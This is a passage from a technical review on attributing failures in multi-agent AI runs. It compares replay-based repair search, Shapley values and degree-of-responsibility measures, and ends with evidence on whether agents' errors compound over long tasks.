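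In the double payment, the two approvals also meet the conditions, but correcting either one alone restores success, so the method stops after three replays, one unmodified and one for each approval. If the company's payments agent had accepted an invoice with only one of the approvals, both single corrections would have failed, and a fourth replay would have shown that correcting both works.

With m candidates left after the first step and p pairs to test, the method needs r(1 + m + p) replays. Testing each of n candidates alone and in every pair needs r(1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) replays.

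Li and colleagues first tried the method on 120 simulated workflows with four agents and 6 to 14 candidates each. A planning agent passed work to two others, and a fourth agent combined their results. Thirty of the workflows needed one repair, 30 needed two repairs together, and 30 needed either one of two repairs. The method recovered the exact family in all 90 of these, using an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for an exhaustive search of singles and pairs.

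Single-event replay used fewer replays, 10.7, but recovered none of the 30 families that needed both repairs. Another method ranked the candidates by a numerical share of responsibility and returned the top two. It identified the pair whenever both repairs were necessary, but it also returned a pair when one repair would have been enough.

The second experiment used the arithmetic team, with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in each role. Each of the 24 cases had three candidates for correction: the two solvers' messages and an irrelevant one. An exhaustive search replays each case once unmodified, three times with a single correction and three times with a pair. Running each of these seven replays three times takes 21 model calls. Graph-Constrained Joint Replay discards the irrelevant message and needs 12 calls if both repairs are necessary and 9 otherwise, an average of 10.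 The method again recovered every family. A language model that read only the failed log named the right family in a third of the cases, but in none of those that needed both repairs.

The perfect scores are little evidence of how well the method would work on ordinary failures. Li and colleagues show that it must find every family whose sets all meet its conditions if replays give fixed results, and they built the test cases to meet those conditions. However, using the graph did reduce the number of replays, by 55% in the simulations and 52% with the language model.

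### What the method leaves out

The method's main practical restrictions are that it needs a correct replacement for every candidate and considers no sets larger than two. Li and colleagues could use the original messages as replacements in their experiments, but in a naturally failed run someone has to write the correction, and a failed replay may only mean that the correction was poor. Because of the size limit, the method would miss a run with three errors that were each enough to make it fail.

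The method's most serious restriction is that it never tests a pair of corrections when one error feeds the other. The remaining 30 simulated workflows each needed such a pair, and the method returned no answer for any of them. Errors in a single agent's run are usually linked this way, since each step normally depends on the history before it. The method would exclude these pairs anyway, because it requires the errors to come from different agents. For the grant application and the cost-estimate run, it would test each correction alone and find nothing.

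The method also relies on a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the links, the share of families the method recovered exactly fell from 1.000 to 0.552. A missing link can make a relevant error seem to have no path to the failure, or hide the point where two errors meet. Graphs inferred from logs probably have such gaps too.

An investigator can avoid these restrictions by ignoring the graph and testing every pair on the list of errors. To test two errors in one agent's run, the investigator restores the run to the step with the earlier error, corrects it, and lets the agent continue to the decision where it made the later error. If the agent errs there again, the investigator corrects that step too. If the agent never reaches that decision, the later correction no longer applies, and the replay is evidence only about the earlier correction.

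### The cost of larger sets

The table gives the number of replays for different numbers of candidates, counting one replay per set. The second and last columns include the unmodified run.

| Candidates | Singles and pairs | Added by sets of three | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 29 | 35 | 128 |
| 14 | 106 | 364 | 16,384 |
| 30 | 466 | 4,060 | about 1.07 billion |

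With 14 candidate corrections, testing each one alone and every pair takes 106 replays, including one with no corrections. Testing every set of three adds 364. Repeating each test ten times would bring the total to 4,700. Restricting the search to root errors often makes it practical. In the TRAVERSE study, runs with at least one mistake averaged nearly three root errors. Three errors have eight combinations, so ten repeats of each would take 80 replays.

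Testing many sets also produces false repairs. Suppose none of the corrections has any effect, but the agent succeeds by luck in one replay out of ten. The chance that a given set succeeds in at least two of three replays is then 2.8%. With 14 candidates, there are 105 singles and pairs, so about three would pass. A false single can also hide a real repair, because the search skips every pair that contains it. The investigator should therefore run new replays of each successful set before adding it to the family.

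### Choosing among the sets

Reiter preferred diagnoses with a single fault because components normally fail independently, so one failure is more likely than two. This reason does not apply to a failed run whose errors are already known. In the family {{2}, {5, 8}}, all three errors happened, so {2} is not a more probable explanation than {5, 8}. The choice between them depends on what the investigator wants to do with the repair.

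Someone trying to rescue the current run usually wants the set of corrections that takes the least work. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs runs in progress. In its example, agents planning a family trip on a $3,000 budget choose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each booking is acceptable by itself, but the total is $600 over budget. The system keeps the route and the transport, searches for new lodging within the remaining $2,280, and finds some for $1,980.

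Instead of listing every possible repair, the system first tries to correct the failed action with the information already available, and revises the remaining plan only if that is not enough. Developers can also supply templates with preferred repairs for recurring tasks. Across 9,000 tasks, accuracy rose from 58.0% without repair to 84.8% with it, while token use increased by 17.9%. Using both levels of repair was more accurate and used fewer tokens than revising the plan every time, which supports trying to correct the action first.

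A developer who wants to prevent future failures should look for corrections that recur across runs. Suppose an agent fails three times. In the first run, it needed either to read a table correctly or to make a final check. In the second, it needed either a newer file or a final check. In the third, it needed both a final check and the right unit. The final check is among the possible corrections for all three runs. Adding it would save the first two, and correcting the unit as well would save the third. If the check always comes last, the earliest-step rule would select the table reading in the first run and the file in the second, so a developer following it would make two changes to save those two runs instead of one.

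A change to an agent may work only some of the time, unlike a correction in a replay. If each of two changes works in 80% of runs, independently of the other, a repair that needs both works in only 64%, which is a good reason to prefer smaller sets. Where either change is enough, as in the double payment, making both would prevent the failure in 96% of runs, so a company may want to improve both approvals.

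## Dividing responsibility among interacting errors

The repair family of the cost-estimate run contains five pairs of corrections, and any one of these pairs would have saved the run. That is enough for someone who only wants to repair it. But a company may have to split the cost of a failure between the teams that maintain its agents, and a developer with time to fix one weakness may want to know which of the four did the most harm. Both need a number for each error. Researchers have taken two measures from other fields, the Shapley value from game theory and the degree of responsibility from work on causation. The two often disagree, because the Shapley value divides a fixed total, while the degree of responsibility measures how close each error came to deciding the outcome alone.

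### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues explain it in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) by imagining that players join a group one at a time. Each player gets credit for how much the group's value changes when they join, and a player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible joining orders.

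For a failed run, the players are the errors. The value v(S) of a set S is the probability of failure when the errors in S are present and the others are absent. With n errors, the share of error i is:

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The last bracket is how much error i raises the probability of failure when the errors in S are already present. The fraction before it is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the errors in S come before i.

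Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this value to divide blame within a group. They rely on a 1985 proof by H. Peyton Young that no other rule has all three of these properties:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole effect, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry.** Two errors that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
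- **Strong monotonicity.** If an error adds at least as much to every combination in one failure as it does in another, its share in the first failure is at least as large.

In Shah's joint-cause test case, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled. Shah keeps the steps in S as they were and resamples the rest. The probability of failure is therefore 0.09 if both steps are resampled, 0.3 if one of them stays wrong, and 1 if both do.

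| Order | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The two shares add up to 0.91, which is how much the failure rate falls when both steps run again. Resampling one step at a time gave effects that added up to 1.61. Shah estimated the shares from simulated runs and got 0.44 and 0.45, with a share near zero for a third step that had no influence, for a total of 0.909.

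If either error is enough to make the run fail, the probability of failure is 0.51 when both steps run again and 1 in every other case. Whichever error is added first raises the probability by 0.49 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.245 when averaged over the two orders. Replaying single steps gave step 1 an effect of 0.49 and step 2 an effect of zero. The Shapley value corrects this because it also includes the effect of step 2 when step 1 is not already wrong.

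### Shares in the cost-estimate run

The four errors in the cost estimate are 1, 2, 3 and 3 thousand euros, and the estimate fails if they total more than 5 thousand. Suppose correcting one item leaves the others unchanged. The errors can be added in 24 orders, and in each order the one that takes the total past the limit gets all the credit. For example, if they are added in order from step 1 to step 4, the total rises from 1 to 3 to 6 thousand, so step 3 gets the credit.

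| Step | Its error (thousand euros) | Sets of earlier errors after which it breaks the limit | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | {2, 3}, {2, 4} | 4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2 | {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3 | {4}, {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} | 8 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 8 | 1/3 |

Steps 1 and 2 get equal shares, although the wiring error is twice the size of the furniture error, because the difference never changes the result. Adding either one to a single error of 3 keeps the total within the limit, and adding either one to both errors of 3 leaves it over the limit. The two errors are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal shares.

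Defining v(S) as the size of the total error, instead of a pass or fail, would distinguish them, because each error would then always add its own amount. The shares would be 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and 3/9. A client who pays for every euro of error would want these figures, but the ones in the table are better suited to a client who simply rejects estimates over the limit.

The shares also depend on where the limit is, even when the errors stay the same.

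| Limit (thousand euros) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With a limit of 7, the furniture error is irrelevant, because no combination of the other errors adds up to exactly 7. With a limit of 8, the estimate fails only if all four errors are present, so the smallest counts as much as the largest. A share therefore describes an error's part in one particular failure and does not measure how bad the error was.

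### The cost of sampling orders

Exact shares require the result of every combination of errors, and 14 errors have 16,384 combinations. The usual solution is to draw orders at random and average the results. Maleki and colleagues show that the number of orders m should be at least:

m = ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable inaccuracy in a share, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding ε, and r is the gap between the largest and smallest contribution an error could make.

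Suppose an investigator has 14 errors and replays each combination once whenever it comes up. The difference between two pass-or-fail results is −1, 0 or 1, so r is 2. Estimating one share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes 738 orders. Each order needs 15 replays, starting with none of the errors and ending with all of them, or 11,070 replays in total. Making all 14 shares this accurate at the same time takes 1,266 orders, according to a bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose what a language model should read. That is almost 19,000 replays, more than it would take to replay every combination once. These bounds allow for the worst case, and fewer orders may be enough in practice, but the number of replays is another good reason to include only root errors.

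Shah pairs each random order with its reverse, which makes the average more stable. He replays a combination again each time it occurs, because reusing an earlier result would hide the variation between replays and make the confidence intervals too narrow. He also adds every step in the order, even when the probability of failure seems to have settled, because stopping early could miss a late step that decides the outcome.

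### What takes the place of an error

An error's Shapley value depends on what the investigator replaces the error with when removing it. Shah resamples the step, which puts the developer at a disadvantage when the agent makes one error much more consistently than the other.

Suppose a failure needs two errors, and the agent repeats the first with probability p and the second with probability q when the step containing it is resampled. The same calculation as before gives the first error a share of (1 − p)(1 + q)/2 and the second a share of (1 − q)(1 + p)/2. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the shares are 0.065 and 0.665. The first error's share is about a tenth of the second's only because resampling seldom removes the first error. Fixing either error would prevent the failure, so if the investigator inserts correct actions instead of resampling, each error gets 0.5.

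The choice matters less when the agent is equally likely to repeat every error. If each misreading in the cost estimate recurs half the time, the shares are 0.115 each for steps 1 and 2 and 0.198 each for steps 3 and 4. They add up to 0.625 instead of 1, but as percentages of that total they are 18%, 18%, 32% and 32%, close to the original shares of one sixth and one third.

Shares also depend on how the investigator counts errors. In the double payment, the purchasing and accounts agents each get half. If the investigator counts the accounts agent's failure to notice last week's payment and its approval of the invoice as separate errors, the double payment appears to need three errors, and each gets a third. The purchasing agent's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, though it did nothing different. An organisation that wants to compare agents can avoid this by treating all of an agent's errors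 as one player.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) consider an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote decided the result, but it would be odd to say that no vote helped cause it. They ask how many other votes would have to change before one voter's choice became decisive. The answer is five, because at 6–5 any remaining supporter could reverse the result by switching.

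Chockler and Halpern define an action's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that action decides the outcome. In an 11–0 election, k is five for each voter, so each has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is zero for each of the six supporters, and each has a degree of 1. The Shapley value would give each voter 1/11 in the unanimous election and each supporter 1/6 in the close one, because its shares must add up to 1.

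For a failed run, the changes are corrections. Correcting one error is never enough to fix the cost estimate, but correcting both errors in any of five pairs is, and every error belongs to at least one of those pairs. k is therefore 1 for every error, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whatever its size.

An investigator who has the repair family can calculate each error's degree of responsibility from it, provided an extra correction never turns a success into a failure. The degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal repair set that contains the error.

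| Run | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Street bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Double payment | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Grant application | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Six detours | 1/6 each | 1/2 each |
| Cost estimate | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 each |

The double payment and the grant application have the same Shapley values, so a developer cannot tell from the shares whether one repair is enough. This is unavoidable because symmetry and efficiency require two interchangeable errors to get half each. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the two runs, because a degree of 1 means that correcting that error alone would have saved the run. However, it ignores how often an error matters. In the cost estimate, step 3 belongs to three repair sets and step 1 to only two, but they have the same degree.

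Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar pair of cases, in which two people throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. If one rock was enough to break it, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and if both were needed, each has a degree of 1. They doubt that either number settles who should pay. Under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from whichever thrower has the money. A company could apply the same principle to its agents by requiring the team behind each necessary error to fix it completely, without dividing responsibility.

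### Blame and what an agent could have known

The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts of the case, including facts the agent could not have known. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before it acted. They calculate it by multiplying the degree of responsibility in each situation the agent considered possible by the probability of that situation, then adding the results.

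In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs the investigator uses. A doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, without knowing that it is dangerous for people with that condition, may be fully responsible for the patient's death but bear no blame. But if the danger was well documented, a court may use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had, which would make the degree of blame high. The definition of an error in agent runs similarly judges each step by what the agent knew at that point.

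Blame can also become too small when agents rely on one another. Suppose the accounts agent in the double payment had good reason to expect the purchasing agent to catch nine duplicates in ten. Approving a duplicate would then lead to a double payment only one time in ten, so the accounts agent's degree of blame is 0.1. If the purchasing agent relied on the accounts agent in the same way, neither has much blame for a payment that both approved.

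Friedenberg and Halpern address this problem with an example of 100 fishermen whose lake loses all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish and concludes, correctly, that holding back would make no difference. Each therefore has almost no blame when judged individually. Friedenberg and Halpern instead judge the group first, by how much it could have lowered the risk and how difficult it would have been to coordinate. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among the fishermen.

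In their committee example, the result depends strongly on beliefs and costs. Seven members vote on a bill that needs four votes, and five vote against it. The group's blame is 0.390, and the blame of one member who voted no is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her a quarter as much, her blame would rise to 0.120 and the group's would stay the same. Applying this method to software agents would require assigning a cost to coordination between them. The method also allows each agent only one action, so it does not yet cover an agent that makes several errors in a run.

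Some philosophers reject dividing responsibility at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compares a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a fixed amount of each. This reasonably describes a joint-cause failure. When two approvals together cause a double payment, neither causes half of it. Assigning half to each is a convention for sharing the cost, and a company can find it useful without believing that it measures anything more.

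### Properties that no method can combine

A company that uses blame to improve its agents will want an agent's blame to fall, or at least not rise, when the agent does better, but the Shapley value does not guarantee this.

Suppose a coding agent works with a reviewing agent that never tests anything. An ambitious patch would score 10 with testing but scores 4 without it, and a simple patch scores 5 either way. If the coding agent writes the ambitious patch, the team falls 6 points short of its best score. Improving the coding agent before the reviewer would gain 1 point, because it would switch to the simple patch, and improving it after the reviewer would gain nothing. The Shapley value averages these two gains, so the coding agent gets 0.5 points of the blame and the reviewer gets the remaining 5.5. If the coding agent switches to the simple patch, the team's score rises from 4 to 5,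 but the agent's blame rises to 2.5. This is because the Shapley value also depends on how the agent would have done with a good reviewer, and with a good reviewer the simple patch scores 5 points less than the ambitious one.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that no method can always divide the whole shortfall, treat equal agents equally, give no blame to agents that make no difference, and avoid raising an agent's blame when it improves the team's result while the others stay the same. They call the last property performance monotonicity. Their proof concerns the average performance of agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions), not the errors in one failed run.

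They compare several methods that each give up one of these properties. Blaming each agent for the improvement from correcting it alone preserves performance monotonicity, but it can assign too much blame in total, or none when several agents have to change together. The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every combination of agents, rather than every order, and can also assign too much blame. Their own method, average participation, divides the improvement each group of agents could have made equally among the members who contribute to it, then averages over all groups. It never assigns too much blame and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves part of the shortfall unexplained.

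The same formulas give different numbers for the cost estimate when the players are its four errors.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each error corrected alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average participation | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.667 |
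| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider an investigator who has only an estimate of how the agents behave. In their simulations, treating the estimate as exact typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They propose giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This protects agents from undeserved blame, but leaves more of the failure unexplained as the evidence gets weaker.

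### Errors that depend on earlier steps

The Shapley value averages over every order of the errors, including orders that could never occur in a run. This matters little when the errors are independent, as they are in the double payment and the cost estimate.

The coding agent that misread the library version is different. Its repair family is {{4}, {7}}, so the misreading at step 4 and the ignored error message at step 7 each get 1/2. The calculation includes a run in which the agent reads the version correctly and still calls the missing function at step 7. An investigator could force that call, but the agent would have had no reason to make it.

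Using only the true order does not solve the problem. Adding the two errors in order of time assigns all the responsibility to step 7, the point of no return, because the run fails only once both are present. Correcting them in the same order assigns it all to step 4, as the earliest-step rule does, because the first correction saves the run. It makes more sense to divide responsibility among root errors only and record the ignored message as a separate weakness.

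In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) propose that an action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the corrected run. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. A widely used definition of causation counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

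Mistakes that an agent would have made later cause a related problem. Suppose an agent deletes a needed file at step 5, and would have deleted it at step 9 if it had still been there. Saving the run takes two corrections, so the deletion at step 5 has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. For a more careful agent that would not have deleted the file again, the degree is 1, so the worse agent is assigned less responsibility for the same act. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting an agent's own hypothetical later mistakes, which gives both agents a degree of 1.

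The researchers tested how much such details matter in a card game called Goofspiel. In one version with 12 actions per game, at least two actions failed the information test in most games under the widely used definition. Correcting for this and for cases like the bodyguard's changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112% in total, depending on the calculation method.

Another way to account for the order of steps is to start with one action and trace its effects forward. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this to a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one failed treatment, overruling the assistant at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. They attribute 37.4 percentage points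 of this to changes in later decisions by the clinician and the assistant, and 44.6 to changes in the patient's condition. They use the Shapley value only to divide the 37.4 points between the two decision-makers. The method shows how one action affected the result, but it does not divide a failure among several errors. It also requires a causal model of the environment, which they had because the patient was simulated.

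### Shares estimated without replay

In their survey of multi-agent systems, Qi and colleagues treat this formal work as the theoretical basis for studying real agent failures. Applying it in full would mean replaying many combinations of errors, so some researchers estimate shares from recorded runs instead. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the researchers predict what would have happened under each combination. According to *Shapley Context Pruning*, if the predicted value of each combination can be off by up to 0.1, a share can be off by up to 0.2, and sampling more orders does not reduce this error.

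Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate Shapley values for agents rather than steps. They multiply each agent's value by the improvement they would expect if that agent alone had performed normally, and suspect the agent with the highest product of being the bottleneck. In a second procedure, they look for causal links between features of the steps, such as their complexity and timing, and rank the steps.

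Multiplying each agent's Shapley value by the improvement from correcting that agent alone undoes much of what the Shapley value was supposed to add. If two agents each make an error that is enough to cause the failure, correcting either one alone brings no improvement, so both products are zero even though each agent's Shapley value is 1/2.

On Who&When, the method found the labelled step in 36.2% of the runs by automatically generated teams and 18.2% of those by the hand-built team. Without the Shapley values, the first figure fell to 24.5%, so they do help find the step. On the automatically generated teams' runs, the full method named the labelled agent 48.5% of the time, less often than a model that simply read the whole log (54.3%). These figures don't measure how well the method divides responsibility, because the dataset attributes each failure to one agent and one step.

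Ma and colleagues also used their diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% for random changes. The diagnoses therefore identified useful places to intervene, but a successful repair provides little evidence about how to divide responsibility among the errors.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use a language model to trace each point that the grader scored in the final answer back to the agents that supplied or transformed the information behind it. If two agents were both indispensable to a point, each gets half of its value. An agent that only rewrote information already available gets nothing. The calculation uses a single recorded run.

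The method's shares match the ordinary Shapley value under certain conditions, including that the order in which agents act makes no difference. In a test built to meet these conditions, three agents answered separate parts of 50 medical questions. The method's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from exact Shapley values, where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing one agent at a time gave 0.575, and asking a model to judge the contributions directly gave 0.479. The method needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the exact calculation.

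This method needs few resources to identify which agents contributed to an answer, but contributing to an answer is not the same as causing a failure. An agent that omits a necessary check may leave nothing in the answer to trace. Jiang and colleagues found that some agents contributed little content yet could ruin the result when their messages were corrupted. Their method also made recurring mistakes in cases relevant to failures. It overlooked alternative routes to the same result, reversed the sign of points the grader had deducted, and divided penalties unevenly when several agents had jointly broken a requirement.

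## Assigning credit when a failure builds up gradually

Repair sets and shares of responsibility both start from a list of errors, but some failed runs have few or no errors to list. Annotators in the TRAVERSE study marked no mistake in 43% of failed runs, and some of those agents may have lost their chance of success gradually. To assign credit in such a run, an investigator has to track how that chance changed from step to step. It is unclear how often failures build up this way. The two best-known models of error in long runs describe a different process, and the results of the main study supporting gradual decline could have other explanations.

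### Two models in which one error decides the run

The simplest model gives every step the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others, and treats any error as fatal. An agent then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

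H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is 68.97, so the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this to 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step can matter a lot on a long task.

Under this model, 70% of failed 69-step runs contain exactly one error, and 69% of failed 200-step runs contain two or more. But each of those errors would have caused the failure on its own, so they are redundant causes, not small losses that add up.

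The other model comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the system's own actions determine which situations it meets next. One mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it may get every later step wrong. If it errs at a rate ε in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can therefore grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε.

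*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss grows with the square of the run's length. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a learner that never gets back on track loses the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. A longer run has more steps where the first error can occur, and an error at any given step leaves more steps to lose. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the learner recovered immediately after each error, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

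Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that some problems do produce this quadratic growth and show when it disappears. If an expert who took over after a mistake could always limit the resulting loss to u steps' worth, the total extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches.

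The squared term in the bound also depends on how the task is scored. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound as the error rate times the task length, T, times the largest total reward a run can earn. If every step can earn a point, the largest total is T and the bound contains T². Most agent tasks instead give a single pass or fail at the end, so the bound is linear in T. In the example with ε = 0.001, the chance of failure is 9.5% at 100 steps and 18.1% at 200, the same as in the model with independent errors. Foster and colleagues also prove that, with a bounded total reward and a suitable training objective, the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with task length. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse.

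In both models of what people call compounding, a single error can decide the run, and the earliest-step rule gives a sensible answer. In an accumulated failure, many steps each lower the chance of success, but none reduces it to zero.

Real agents do not fit the assumption of constant accuracy well either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes a robotic agent that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when the task takes three moves. If accuracy were constant, a success rate below 5% over three moves would require an accuracy below 37% on each. The individual steps are harder in longer tasks, possibly because errors lead to more errors.

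### Whether errors breed errors

Wrong steps cluster in recorded runs, but differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the errors in a model's history while keeping the task fixed.

In one experiment, each model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

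Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even when the total it started from was already wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward did not count as a new error. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

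When the history contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history lowered accuracy by itself. Adding errors lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

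The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right result, or removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have protected them. Most current agents reason before they act, so the result for the other models may be weak evidence about them. The task also offered only one kind of action and gave no feedback when an answer was wrong.

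Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a similar experiment with an agent based on Qwen3-8B that carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text.

Harder tasks could explain that gap, so they interrupted runs a quarter or halfway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The insertions did not change the simulated house or the number of actions the agent had left. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same amount of text. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

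| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This is good evidence that a record of errors harms later performance in this setting, but the effect is small compared with the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. The effect also shows no sign of compounding. Going from one failed action to three lowered success further, but so did going from one neutral turn to three, and the difference between failed actions and neutral turns stayed about the same.

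Wang, An and colleagues also found that success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when they deleted one failed turn from a history and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted two. These gains are harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the text, and only some runs had two failures to delete. None of these tests covers the damage an error does outside the text, such as a deleted file or a wasted step, because the inserted actions did not change the environment.

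### Lee's evidence for gradual drift

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) makes the most direct argument that agents fail gradually. Lee used published runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents work with applications such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. The runs cover 22 models and 108 tasks, with three recorded attempts for 2,286 pairs of a model and a task. In 515 of those pairs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Comparing attempts within a pair holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant.

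For each task, Lee found the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other developers' families. This was possible for 488 of the mixed pairs. A run's adherence to this usual path is the number of tools it shares with the set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either. If the set is {A, B, C} and the run uses A, B and D, they share two of four tools, so adherence is 0.5.

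Average adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same pair (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). The gap remained when Lee adjusted for run length, ignored tools specific to the task's subject, or changed the threshold from one half.

Lee then measured the gap at different points in the run, using the 454 pairs with enough data.

| Share of the run completed | Adherence gap | p-value |
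|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.0001 |

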